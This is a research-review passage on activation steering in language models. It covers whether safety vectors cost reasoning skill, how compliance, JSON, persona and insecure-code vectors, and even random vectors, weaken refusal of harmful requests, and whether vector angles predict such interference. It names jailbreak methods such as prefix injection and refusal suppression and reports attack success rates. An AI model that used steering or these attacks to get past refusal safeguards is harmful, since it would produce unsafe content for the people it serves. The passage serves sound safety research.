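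The results don't support a firm ranking of the models either. Mistral kept 4 of its 5 steered cases at the 1-point budget, while Llama 2 kept none of its 3. But at the 3-point budget, Mistral had the lowest survival rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, 12 of 14.

### Losses outside the budget

Of the three protected benchmarks, MMLU was often closest to the limit in Llama 3.1, and HellaSwag was often closest in the other three models. But the largest loss was in a skill that the budget didn't cover.

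Raj tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically supported, but the other 42 vectors may still have lowered accuracy, because the test had only 64 questions, each worth 1.6 points. If steering spoiled nine correct answers and fixed three wrong ones, the measured loss would be 9.4 points, but the confidence interval would run from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of 1.

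The average is more reliable than any single result, though every result comes from the same 64 questions. It combines all seven behaviours and both steering directions, so it does not estimate how much steering towards refusal alone reduces skill.

Steering also made general text prediction worse. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 6.63% on a set of Wikipedia articles. Stronger steering tended to do more damage. Relative steering strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the worsening in text prediction and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K.

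Scores on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, may have fallen more than the others only because of how Raj selected steering strengths. Raj rejected every strength that damaged MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag too much, but did not filter on GSM8K. A fair comparison of fragility would measure all four benchmarks at the same strengths without selecting on any of them.

Answer length probably matters as well. A multiple-choice test scores the model's preference among given answers, whereas a GSM8K solution has to be written out, with the vector added at every token. Suppose steering adds a 0.05% chance of a fatal slip at each token. That would barely affect a one-token answer, but a 200-token solution would have about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such slip. If this is right, long mathematical and coding answers should be among the first to get worse.

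Raj also tested safety steering on written answers, using 24 prompts per behaviour in each model and a judge model that scored the responses from 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35, but steering towards refusal did not raise the refusal score, which was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with it. Arditi and colleagues did increase refusals in written answers with their vectors, so the problem probably lies in how Raj's refusal vector was made or in the limited strength that the budget allowed. In either case, an operator who tuned this vector on multiple-choice questions could have made the model worse at mathematics without getting any more refusals in written answers.

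Steering away from refusal had its own problem. In Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 responses were still running after 4,096 tokens.

### A benchmark in which reasoning barely moved

A larger study seems to contradict these results on reasoning. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), the later version of a 2025 benchmark called SteeringControl, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 18 datasets. One method adds CAA vectors. Two either delete a mean-difference direction from the activations or reset it to its average level on contrasting examples. The remaining two add principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most.

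The team steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias, or to stop refusing harmful requests, and measured what else changed. The table gives the typical size of these unintended changes in percentage points. The figures are root-mean-square averages, so rises and falls don't cancel out.

| What changed | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
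| Refusal of harmful requests | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Social behaviours such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Reasoning changed by about one point, while some safety-related behaviours changed several times as much. Most of the changes were for the worse. When the team removed refusal, 99% of the squared change in social behaviours was harmful.

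Steering Llama towards better moral judgement improved its moral judgement by up to 21.2%, but with two of the methods it also became more biased and invented more facts. These results suggest that a safety vector may interfere more with other safety goals than with reasoning.

Siu and colleagues obtained these reasoning figures after discarding any combination of layer and steering strength that noticeably changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions. This filter is sensible in practice, but it favours settings with small side effects. The two principal-component methods made Llama 3.1 answer 1% and 7% of harmful validation requests with the filter, and 58% and 52% without it. Across the benchmark, removing the filter often more than doubled the side effects.

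Three of the five methods barely affected refusal under the filter, and the 0.9 in the table averages their results with those of the effective methods. Even so, the effective methods can't have done great damage, since reasoning changed by less than 2 points whichever behaviour the team steered.

The tests were also short. The two reasoning datasets, GPQA (expert-level science and other subjects) and ARC-Challenge, were multiple-choice, and the models answered each question with a single token. A separate test on long documents found changes of at most 6.1 points, but Llama 3.1 had little skill to lose on it. The model scored only 26.1% before steering, and random guessing would give a score of about 25% on the test's four-option questions.

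On this reading, the two studies are compatible, because both found that steering can leave short-answer scores nearly intact, and only Raj tested mathematics written out in full.

Siu and colleagues also steered models only away from refusal, because earlier work had found that steering towards it makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The largest side effects in the table therefore come from making a model less safe. Reversing their signs would not give the effects of a safety vector, because deleting a direction can only remove what is already there, whereas adding a vector can push activations far outside their usual range.

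### Refusal steering with sparse autoencoders

Researchers also hoped that more precise directions, found with sparse autoencoders, would do less damage. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so a refusal feature should contain less unrelated material than a difference of averages.

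In an early test of this idea, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues amplified refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The model became harder to trick into answering harmful requests, but it scored lower on general benchmarks, whose questions were harmless.

More recent results give little reason to think that such features are cleaner. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They steered towards general concepts, not safety, and took the concepts from a sparse autoencoder's list, which should have favoured steering with the autoencoder. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the user's instruction and its fluency. The table shows changes in the 9B model for English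 instructions and 50 concepts, with each method at its best overall strength.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Trained vectors at all layers, with strength varying by token | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Written instruction | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean-difference vector from shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

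Steering with the sparse-autoencoder feature lowered relevance by 1.5 points for each point of concept gained. The ratio was 0.8 for the mean-difference vector and 0.14 for the trained vectors. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable here, because the vector pushes the model towards a topic that the user didn't ask about. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how one finds the vector. Experiments that make a safety vector by subtracting averages may overstate how much skill a model has to lose when it is steered towards safety.

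Yang and colleagues combined 11 side effects, including losses on MMLU, competition mathematics and instruction-following, into one score. In both models, any activation method that made the model express the concept more strongly than a written instruction did also had larger combined side effects.

Their results also show why skill scores can't replace safety scores. When they ranked the methods by each side effect, most of the rankings for the 9B model broadly agreed, but the ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

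### Does any push of that size cause the loss?

A safety vector could lower a task score because of what it represents, or just because it disturbs the model. A better choice of direction could avoid the loss in the first case, but if steering in any direction does the same damage, the only remedy is to steer less strongly.

Raj ran three kinds of control at each of the 109 distinct settings that the budgets had selected, with 20 vectors of each kind:

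- Random directions had the same length as the real vector. They hardly moved the target behaviour, so the size of the push can't explain the real vectors' 12.4-point effect.
- Vectors with shuffled labels came from the same examples, but with the two members of each pair swapped at random. They also averaged close to zero, though with more spread. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled versions in about 73% of settings, compared with 96% for the random directions.
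- The last kind were random directions whose strength Raj adjusted until they changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. They too had almost no effect on the behaviour, so general disruption can't explain it either.

These controls show that the behavioural change depends on the direction, but Raj never measured skill under the random vectors, so we can't tell whether the skill loss does too. A random vector of the same length might have lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points, or not at all. The correlation between steering strength and skill loss doesn't settle this, since a stronger push should do more damage whether or not the direction matters.

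Yang and colleagues come closer to an answer. In their table, a vector computed from shuffled labels did almost no damage to relevance or fluency, even with a slightly larger multiplier than the real mean-difference vector. But subtracting the averages of two randomly mixed groups usually gives a short vector, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting for length. The shuffled vector may have done little damage because it changed the model's activations less.

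Reversing the vectors avoids this problem because their length stays the same. At low strengths, some vectors raised the 2B model's MMLU score. When Yang and colleagues reversed them, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. If only length mattered, the original and reversed vectors would have had the same effect. So at low strength, at least part of the side effect depends on direction, as the first-order theory predicts. The test used general concepts and one benchmark, so it doesn't show how much of a safety vector's damage depends on direction, especially at high strength.

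A mean-difference vector might do more damage than a random vector even if its subject had nothing to do with safety, because mean-difference vectors overlap more with the sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues measured. A good control would be a vector for something harmless, such as formal style, built in the same way and scaled to the same length. If it lowered GSM8K scores as much as a refusal vector did, safety would not be the cause.

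### Why these tests can't detect interactions

All these experiments add one vector at a time, so they measure each vector's side effects but not how two vectors interact. A safety vector that does little harm to an ordinary model could still weaken the gain from a skill vector.

Raj's frozen settings would be a convenient starting point for a test with all four conditions. The test would also need to measure the skill that the second vector is meant to improve. If Raj had tested only the three protected benchmarks, most of the settings chosen at the 3-point budget would have looked safe, and the 10-point average loss in mathematics would have gone unnoticed.

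## Audits that steer for usefulness and measure safety

A vector meant to make a model more useful can also make it answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even if the vector was built without harmful examples. The size of the safety loss varies widely between studies, probably in part because researchers choose the steering strength differently.

### Two vectors built from harmless data

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who steers a model to improve it before release and does not want to weaken its safeguards. They built two steering vectors for each of three open chat models.

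For the compliance vector, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. They took the main direction in which the activations varied, pointed it towards compliance, and added it at nine layers. For the JSON vector, they took the mean difference in activations between 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read. They added this vector at one layer, adjusting its strength at each token so that the activation's component along the vector matched the average for prompts that asked for JSON.

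Both vectors had their intended effects. The table shows percentages, and each usefulness test used 100 prompts. The last three columns show refusals of harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark, so lower numbers there are worse.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering | Harmful requests refused, no steering | With compliance vector | With JSON vector |
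|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9 → 6 | 61 → 74 | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 → 0 | 63 → 69 | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 18 → 1 | 69 → 81 | 85 | 53 | 70 |

The team also measured unsafe answers directly, using 400 plain harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. Compliance steering raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, or from 8 unsafe answers to 154. The benefit was that refusals of harmless requests fell from 2 in 100 to none. JSON steering raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%, or 46 unsafe answers.

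The exact size of the loss in Llama-3 is uncertain. A second HarmBench comparison in the same paper gives 4% and 36%. On SorryBench, compliance steering lowered refusals from 25% to 11% according to one automated judge, and from 86% to 30% according to another. The two refusal rates for the unsteered model are far apart, but steering reduced refusals by either measure.

The compliance result is the less surprising of the two, since the vector was meant to reduce refusals. Its examples were all harmless, but they contrasted refusing with complying, and a model may use much the same internal mechanism to refuse any request. Joad and colleagues found a similar effect in the opposite direction: their refusal vectors increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

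The team also chose the compliance vector's strength in a way that favoured a large safety loss. They looked for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate, which they measured on harmful SorryBench questions. They then used the strength chosen on Llama-3, about 1.3, for the other models too.

The JSON result matters more for combining safety and skill. Both halves of each JSON example were requests the model should answer, so the vector had no obvious reason to affect refusal. If a formatting vector can weaken safety, then harmless training data and a harmless goal are not enough to prevent this. A useful control would give an unsteered model the same harmful requests with a written instruction to use JSON. If unsafe answers rose just as much, the increase would come from the format rather than the steering.

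Steering towards other desirable traits has had similar side effects. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown. This raised the model's attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. Corrigibility is usually considered a safety property, so the vector improved one kind of safety while weakening another.

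### How a formatting vector could weaken refusal

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering makes the model represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. In their account, the model is then less likely to begin its answer with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from those first few words.

Suppose the model refuses when a harmfulness score, w·h, exceeds a threshold, where h is the residual stream and w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding αv to h changes the score by α(w·v). If this change is negative and large enough, a harmful request's score falls below the threshold and the model no longer refuses it.

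There is good evidence that such a direction exists, because a linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests at every layer of unsteered Llama-3. The evidence that steering moves requests across the boundary is weaker. Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a flat map, and drew a line on the map between the two groups. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But t-SNE distorts distances, and the researchers call the line only illustrative. The crossings also don't match the changes in behaviour. The two shares are almost equal, but in the table above compliance steering lowered Llama-3's refusals by 14 points and JSON steering by only 2.

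A better test would measure the harmfulness score in the full space, then restore the score to its value before steering while leaving the rest of the steering in place. If refusals didn't return, something other than the change in score would have weakened them.

To test whether steering shifts the opening words, the team took 125 harmful answers written by another model. At each token, they compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In both Llama-3 and Gemma, the difference was greatest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off at a lower value. This fits the proposal, but KL divergence doesn't show which words became more likely, and a change from one refusal phrase to another would also raise it. Later tokens may differ less simply because both models are continuing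 a harmful answer that is already under way.

The sample outputs give more direct evidence. Steered answers opened with agreement or the start of a JSON structure where the original model had refused. This clash would be expected if skill vectors and refusal both depend on how an answer opens. A proper test of that explanation would add up the probability of all common refusal openings before and after steering. If unsafe answers increased while that total stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong.

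The claim that the rest of an answer follows from its opening comes from the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, which Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment in 2024. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens helpfully tends to continue that way. Xiong and colleagues kept steering throughout the answer, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the opening from the effect of continued steering.

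Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They steered only the prompt and the next three decoding steps, and their models still produced harmful answers of up to several hundred tokens, so the steering doesn't have to continue throughout the answer. But later tokens also draw on the steered prompt, so the opening words may not be the only cause. One test would be to start a steered model's answer with a refusal. If the model still supplied the harmful content, the opening would matter less than the theory implies.

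### Random vectors can weaken refusal too

The JSON vector may have weakened refusal merely by disturbing the model. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to two chat models and gave them 100 harmful requests. On average, Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. The paper's original abstract reports that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. A later abstract lowers the range to 1–13% and reports a comparable effect from sparse-autoencoder features for harmless concepts.

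On that evidence, 11.5% unsafe answers is not remarkable. But the random vectors were 1.5 to 2 times as long as a typical activation, which is very strong steering. The JSON vector moved activations only as far as a real request for JSON would, at least along its own direction, so it probably changed them much less. Testing whether the JSON direction is especially harmful would require comparing it with random vectors of the same length at the same layer, but Xiong and colleagues compare their steered models only with unsteered ones.

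### Safety that survives ordinary tests

Another audit found much smaller losses on plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They asked whether the vectors changed only what they were meant to change, which they call specificity, and divided it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated skills stay intact.
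- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact, here the refusal of genuinely harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also holds up under unusual conditions, here adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards.

They tested five steering methods. The table gives the results for mean-difference vectors. Each unsteered score is in percent, followed by the change in points after steering. The last two columns show the share of answers that a classifier judged safe.

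| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84, +8 | 55, −7 | 45, +5 | 97, −4 | 55, −28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84, +10 | 62, −3 | 19, −1 | 88, −2 | 60, −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68, +32 | 49, +1 | 31, +1 | 95, −8 | 92, −15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63, +18 | 29, 0 | 0, 0 | 92, +4 | 60, −16 |

General specificity mostly survived, although one trained vector lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. Mathematics held up better than in Raj's experiments, where GSM8K fell by about 10 points on average. Goyal and Daumé steered at one token position instead of at every token, which may have spared the long written solutions. (Gemma's zero tells us nothing, because the model failed to follow the required answer format even without steering.)

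Control specificity also mostly held. One method lowered safety on plain harmful requests by 10 points in the larger Llama model, and three methods lowered it by 7 or 8 points in the smaller one. Robust specificity failed, with safety under adversarial prompts falling by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Adversarial prompting enlarges the safety loss in these tests, and it also raises the total share of unsafe answers from Xiong and colleagues' steered models.

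The threshold account of refusal can explain why some safety losses appear only under adversarial prompts. Suppose the model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 0, and that plain harmful requests score about 5 while adversarial ones score about 1. If a steering vector lowers every score by 2, the model will still refuse the plain requests but answer the adversarial ones. If the vector lowers every score by 6, the model will answer both. Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial prompts moved the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, although their evidence is again a two-dimensional plot.

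Much of the difference between the two audits may come from how the steering strengths were chosen. Goyal and Daumé picked the strength that most increased answers to harmless requests, with a penalty for answers to harmful ones, whereas Xiong and colleagues looked for low refusal on harmful questions. When Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples, it made little further difference, perhaps because their choice of strength already protected refusal.

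Xiong and colleagues built a compliance vector from both harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. With this mixed vector, the attack success rate on Llama-3 was 5%, compared with 36% for the original vector. So steering towards compliance need not cause this loss of safety, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to learn and remove the harmful part of a vector. But in Xiong and colleagues' test, Llama-3 refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering and 1% with the mixed vector, so the test could barely show whether the vector was still useful.

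The same weakness appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document rather than their memory. With mean-difference steering, Llama 3.1 8B followed a document that contradicted its memory 52% of the time, up from 35%. Its accuracy barely changed without a document, but fell from 46% to 25% with an irrelevant one. The vector had made the model rely more on documents in general, whether or not they were relevant.

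### Vectors taken from narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can also derive a steering vector from a fine-tuned model, and the vector may affect behaviour beyond the fine-tuning task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reported a similar effect from a vector optimised on a single example.

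Cao and colleagues tested this more widely, using six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code, then gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same coding prompts. They took the average difference between the two versions' activations as a steering vector and added it to the original model. On two sets of harmful requests covering 16 categories, the original models gave coherent harmful answers at most 4.3% of the time. Steering raised the rates to between 11% and 58% on one set and between 15% and 62% on the other.

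"Misalignment" is too strong a term for what Cao and colleagues measured. They counted harmful answers to harmful requests, whereas the original finding was about harmful answers to ordinary open-ended questions. Their result shows a broad loss of refusal, but not whether the steered models would volunteer anything harmful.

They also argue that steering is more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from. This is clear in some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the rates on one benchmark were 20.5% with steering and 0.6% with fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 23.3% and 19.8%, too close to rank on 313 requests. A separate test with the same steering strength and layers gave 33.5%, so the measurement is not very stable.

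The control gave the most encouraging result for combining safety with coding skill. A vector taken from fine-tuning on secure code produced no harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B, and almost every response was coherent. The content of the training data therefore seems to matter a great deal. The team used the same multiplier for both vectors but did not match their lengths, so the secure-code vector may have steered the model less strongly. They also did not measure whether it improved the model's coding.

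In another test on Qwen3.5-27B, increasing the multiplier from 1 to 2.5 raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 37.4%. At a multiplier of 5, the rate fell to zero, but only 4 of the 313 responses were still coherent.

### Small models and easy skills

The three models that Xiong and colleagues steered date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Goyal and Daumé's models are no larger. The insecure-code experiments include newer and bigger models, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found safety losses across six models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models. But the JSON result, the best evidence that an unrelated skill can interfere with safety, comes only from the older models. Newer models might be more resistant if their safety training reaches beyond the first few tokens.

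Producing valid JSON and refusing less often are also easier goals than solving hard problems. The conference abstract of *Steering Externalities* adds truthfulness and reasoning vectors to the list of those that weaken safety, but gives no separate figures for them. None of these audits measures refusal under the mathematics vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. Those vectors would be a good test of the proposed mechanism, since one of them worked largely by changing the first word of the answer. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B would suit the experiment because it can refuse harmful requests and already has such vectors.

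## Whether the angle between two directions predicts their interference

If the angle between a new vector and the refusal direction predicted how much the vector would reduce safety, an operator could reject bad vectors without running an audit. Two studies from 2026 tested this relationship and appear to disagree. The cosine of the angle accounted for most of the variation in safety side effects in the first study, but very little in the second, which covered many more pairs of behaviours.

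### Nine vectors and one refusal direction

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports the more favourable result, from tests on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers built CAA vectors for nine traits with no obvious connection to refusal, including sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They added each vector at one layer and measured the attack success rate on harmful requests. They then repeated the test with two simple attacks, prefix injection, which tells the model to begin with a sentence that agrees to the request, and refusal suppression, which forbids apologies and words such as "cannot".

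Steering changed the attack success rate by −50 to +57 points. For each vector, the team took the rate at a multiplier of 1.5, subtracted the rate at −1.5, and divided by 3 to get a slope. In each model, they regressed the nine vectors' slopes on their cosines with the refusal direction. The table gives R², the share of the variation in slopes that the cosine accounts for.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
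|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The paper's main text reports the middle column, where R² is at least 0.85 in the five larger models and 0.02 in the smallest, the 3B model. In the other columns, R² depends less clearly on model size. The 3B model reached 0.88 under refusal suppression, while Gemma and the 14B model each fell to just over 0.6 in one condition. The 0.02 may partly reflect how little there was to predict, since steering under prefix injection changed the 3B model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average. This can't fully explain it, because steering changed Llama's rate on plain requests by only 1.5 points and its R² was 0.90.

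Vectors that pointed towards refusal made the models safer. In Qwen2.5 7B under prefix injection, a 0.1 increase in the cosine was associated with a slope 12.5 points lower per unit of multiplier. The angle also matched the effect on harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the anti-LGBTQ vector pointed towards refusal and sharply raised the false refusal rate, while a self-awareness vector pointed away from refusal and lowered it. So the cosine seems to predict how readily a model refuses in general, which fits the indiscriminate refusals that Joad and colleagues found.

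Each regression used only nine vectors. With so few points, a correlation of −0.93 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to −0.98, so the true R² could be about 0.5 instead of 0.87. The cosines also fell into two clusters, one on each side of zero. A line through two clusters can fit well even if the cosine doesn't predict how the vectors rank within either one.

The team did not test whether angles predict losses of skill. They concluded that steering preserved general ability, but MMLU accuracy fell by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 and rose by up to 12.3 in Qwen2.5 7B. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the scores of all four Qwen models changed by less than a tenth of a point in every listed condition, which is suspiciously stable for steered models.

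### Removing the refusal component

The same team then removed each vector's overlap with the refusal direction. With r as the refusal direction scaled to length one, the cleaned vector is

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r.

Cleaning reduced the average change in attack success rate by only 11% in the smallest Qwen model and by 15% to 25% in the others. In the 14B model under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. If the overlap caused the whole side effect, cleaning should have eliminated it.

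The cosine can predict an effect that the overlap mostly doesn't cause, so it can account for 91% of the variation in that condition even though removing the overlap eliminates only 16% of the effect. For example, suppose the attack success rate falls by 20 points for each unit of shift along r and by 80 points for each unit along a perpendicular direction s. If all nine vectors have the same length, and each vector's component along r equals its component along s, then the cosine with r predicts the side effects perfectly, but deleting the r component removes only 20% of each.

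The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions and they removed only one. They also suggest that later layers rebuild the refusal component from what remains of the vector. One could test these explanations by adding the cleaned vector and holding the refusal component at its unsteered value in every later layer. If the side effect vanished, rebuilding would be the better explanation.

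### A weaker relationship across many behaviours

To ask the same question without singling out refusal, Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the effect on the other six, at seven depths in each of the four models. This gave 42 ordered pairs of behaviours for each of 28 combinations of model and depth, or 1,176 measurements. Every added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation. For each measurement, the model chose between two answers, and Raj recorded how much steering changed the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour that was not steered.

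The rank correlation between signed cosine and signed transfer was 0.29. It was positive in all four models, and chance is a poor explanation for it. Raj recomputed the correlation for all 5,040 relabellings of the seven behaviours, and the p-value of about 1 in 5,040 implies that no false labelling matched the true one. The correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the transfer was only 0.04. The angle therefore weakly predicted which way a side effect would go, but it was almost no help in predicting how large the effect would be.

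The side effects were small. Their average size was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths.

### How both results can be right

The first study had only one target, refusal, and the team chose its direction by testing candidates, as Arditi and colleagues did. That direction is probably close to the one along which refusal actually changes. Raj's target directions were mean-difference vectors at fixed depths, which Raj did not choose for their effect on behaviour.

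Effect sizes are also harder to predict when there are several targets, because some behaviours are easier to change than others. Suppose behaviour A changes by 10 points for each unit of overlap and behaviour B by 1 point. A vector with an overlap of 0.1 with A changes it by 1 point, while a vector with an overlap of 0.5 with B changes it by half a point. Overlap predicts the signs correctly, but the larger overlap has the smaller effect. Pooling targets like these would produce something like Raj's pattern, and a regression on refusal alone would avoid the problem.

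The two studies also compared different steering strengths. One subtracted the result at −1.5 from the result at 1.5, which cancels the curvature term and leaves mainly the first-order effect, the part that an angle might predict. Raj compared a single positive strength with no steering, which leaves the curvature term in.

The outcome measures differ too. A two-choice probability changes little when the model is already confident. A push that raises the probability from 50% to 73% would raise it from 98% to only 99.3%. This makes the measured effect smaller but keeps its sign, which again fits Raj's results. Attack success rates also have floors and ceilings, but the two attacks brought most models closer to the point where a small push changes the answer.

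### A test with 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested some of these explanations on a larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a list of 67 in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used only vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. A judge model scored the written responses from 1 to 4, and the researchers fitted each side effect as a slope over five steering strengths.

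Between 33% and 50% of pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale. The cosine accounted for at most 19% of the variation on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of five alternative similarity measures accounted for 23%. So the angle is not a good predictor across many targets, even with a range of strengths, validated steering vectors and written responses. Ong and colleagues also found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured, which supports the explanation based on unequal targets.

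Ong and colleagues' result for refusal is harder to reconcile with the first study. They found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B, where the first study's nine-vector regressions had given an R² of 0.85 to 0.92. But Ong and colleagues steered it at layer 13 of 28, and the other team at layer 19. They also pooled six kinds of prompts. Only one kind contained borderline-harmful requests, and a vector can't reduce refusals on prompts that the model would never refuse.

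The deciding experiment would therefore use Qwen2.5 7B and one large set of vectors, and change one thing at a time. It would compare:

- layer 13 with layer 19
- a refusal direction chosen by its effect with a plain mean-difference vector
- harmful requests with mixed prompts
- a slope through zero with a single positive strength
- written answers with two-choice probabilities

For instance, if the correlation stayed high under every change except a change of layer, the angle would be a useful predictor only near the layers that determine whether the model refuses. Repeating the experiment with other target behaviours would show whether the result is specific to refusal.

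A third study suggests that the answer also depends on the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards personality traits in *Persona Non Grata*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the conscientiousness vector pointed away from refusal more than any other trait vector did. When they combined it with the agreeableness vector, the model gave unsafe answers to 82% of harmful requests, although the same personality was among the safest when they described it in the prompt. In this model, the angle predicted safety under steering better than the meaning of the trait did. But the relationship did not hold for combinations of traits in Qwen3.5 9B, and in Gemma 3 27B the attack success rate stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% whatever the personality, so there was almost no variation for the angle to predict.

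Evidence about skills is scarcer and no more encouraging. Function vectors make a model carry out a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a vector computed from one template worked on a differently worded template for the same task. Task identity accounted for 40% to 58% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the cosine between the two templates' vectors accounted for at most 1.1 percentage points more. In each model, thousands of cases had a cosine above 0.80 but accuracy below 40%.

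### Side effects that run in opposite directions

Whatever the layer or prompt, the cosine of a with b equals the cosine of b with a, so it cannot predict different side effects for steering along a and steering along b. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly changed the other, Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

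In first-order theory, two orthogonal steering vectors can still interfere, because the vector that steers a behaviour need not be the gradient of that behaviour's score. In a two-dimensional example, a = (1, 0) steers behaviour A and b = (0, 1) steers behaviour B, so the cosine between them is zero. The gradient of A's score is (1, −0.5), and the gradient of B's score is (0.5, 1). Adding a raises A's score by 1 and B's by 0.5, while adding b raises B's score by 1 and lowers A's by 0.5.

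In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found similar asymmetries in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each behaviour, such as refusing to help with deception or copyright infringement, by two directions instead of one. They deleted those directions and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed on other kinds of request. Greater overlap indicated which pairs could affect each other but did not reliably predict how strongly, since some pairs with high overlap had weak effects and some with low overlap had strong ones.

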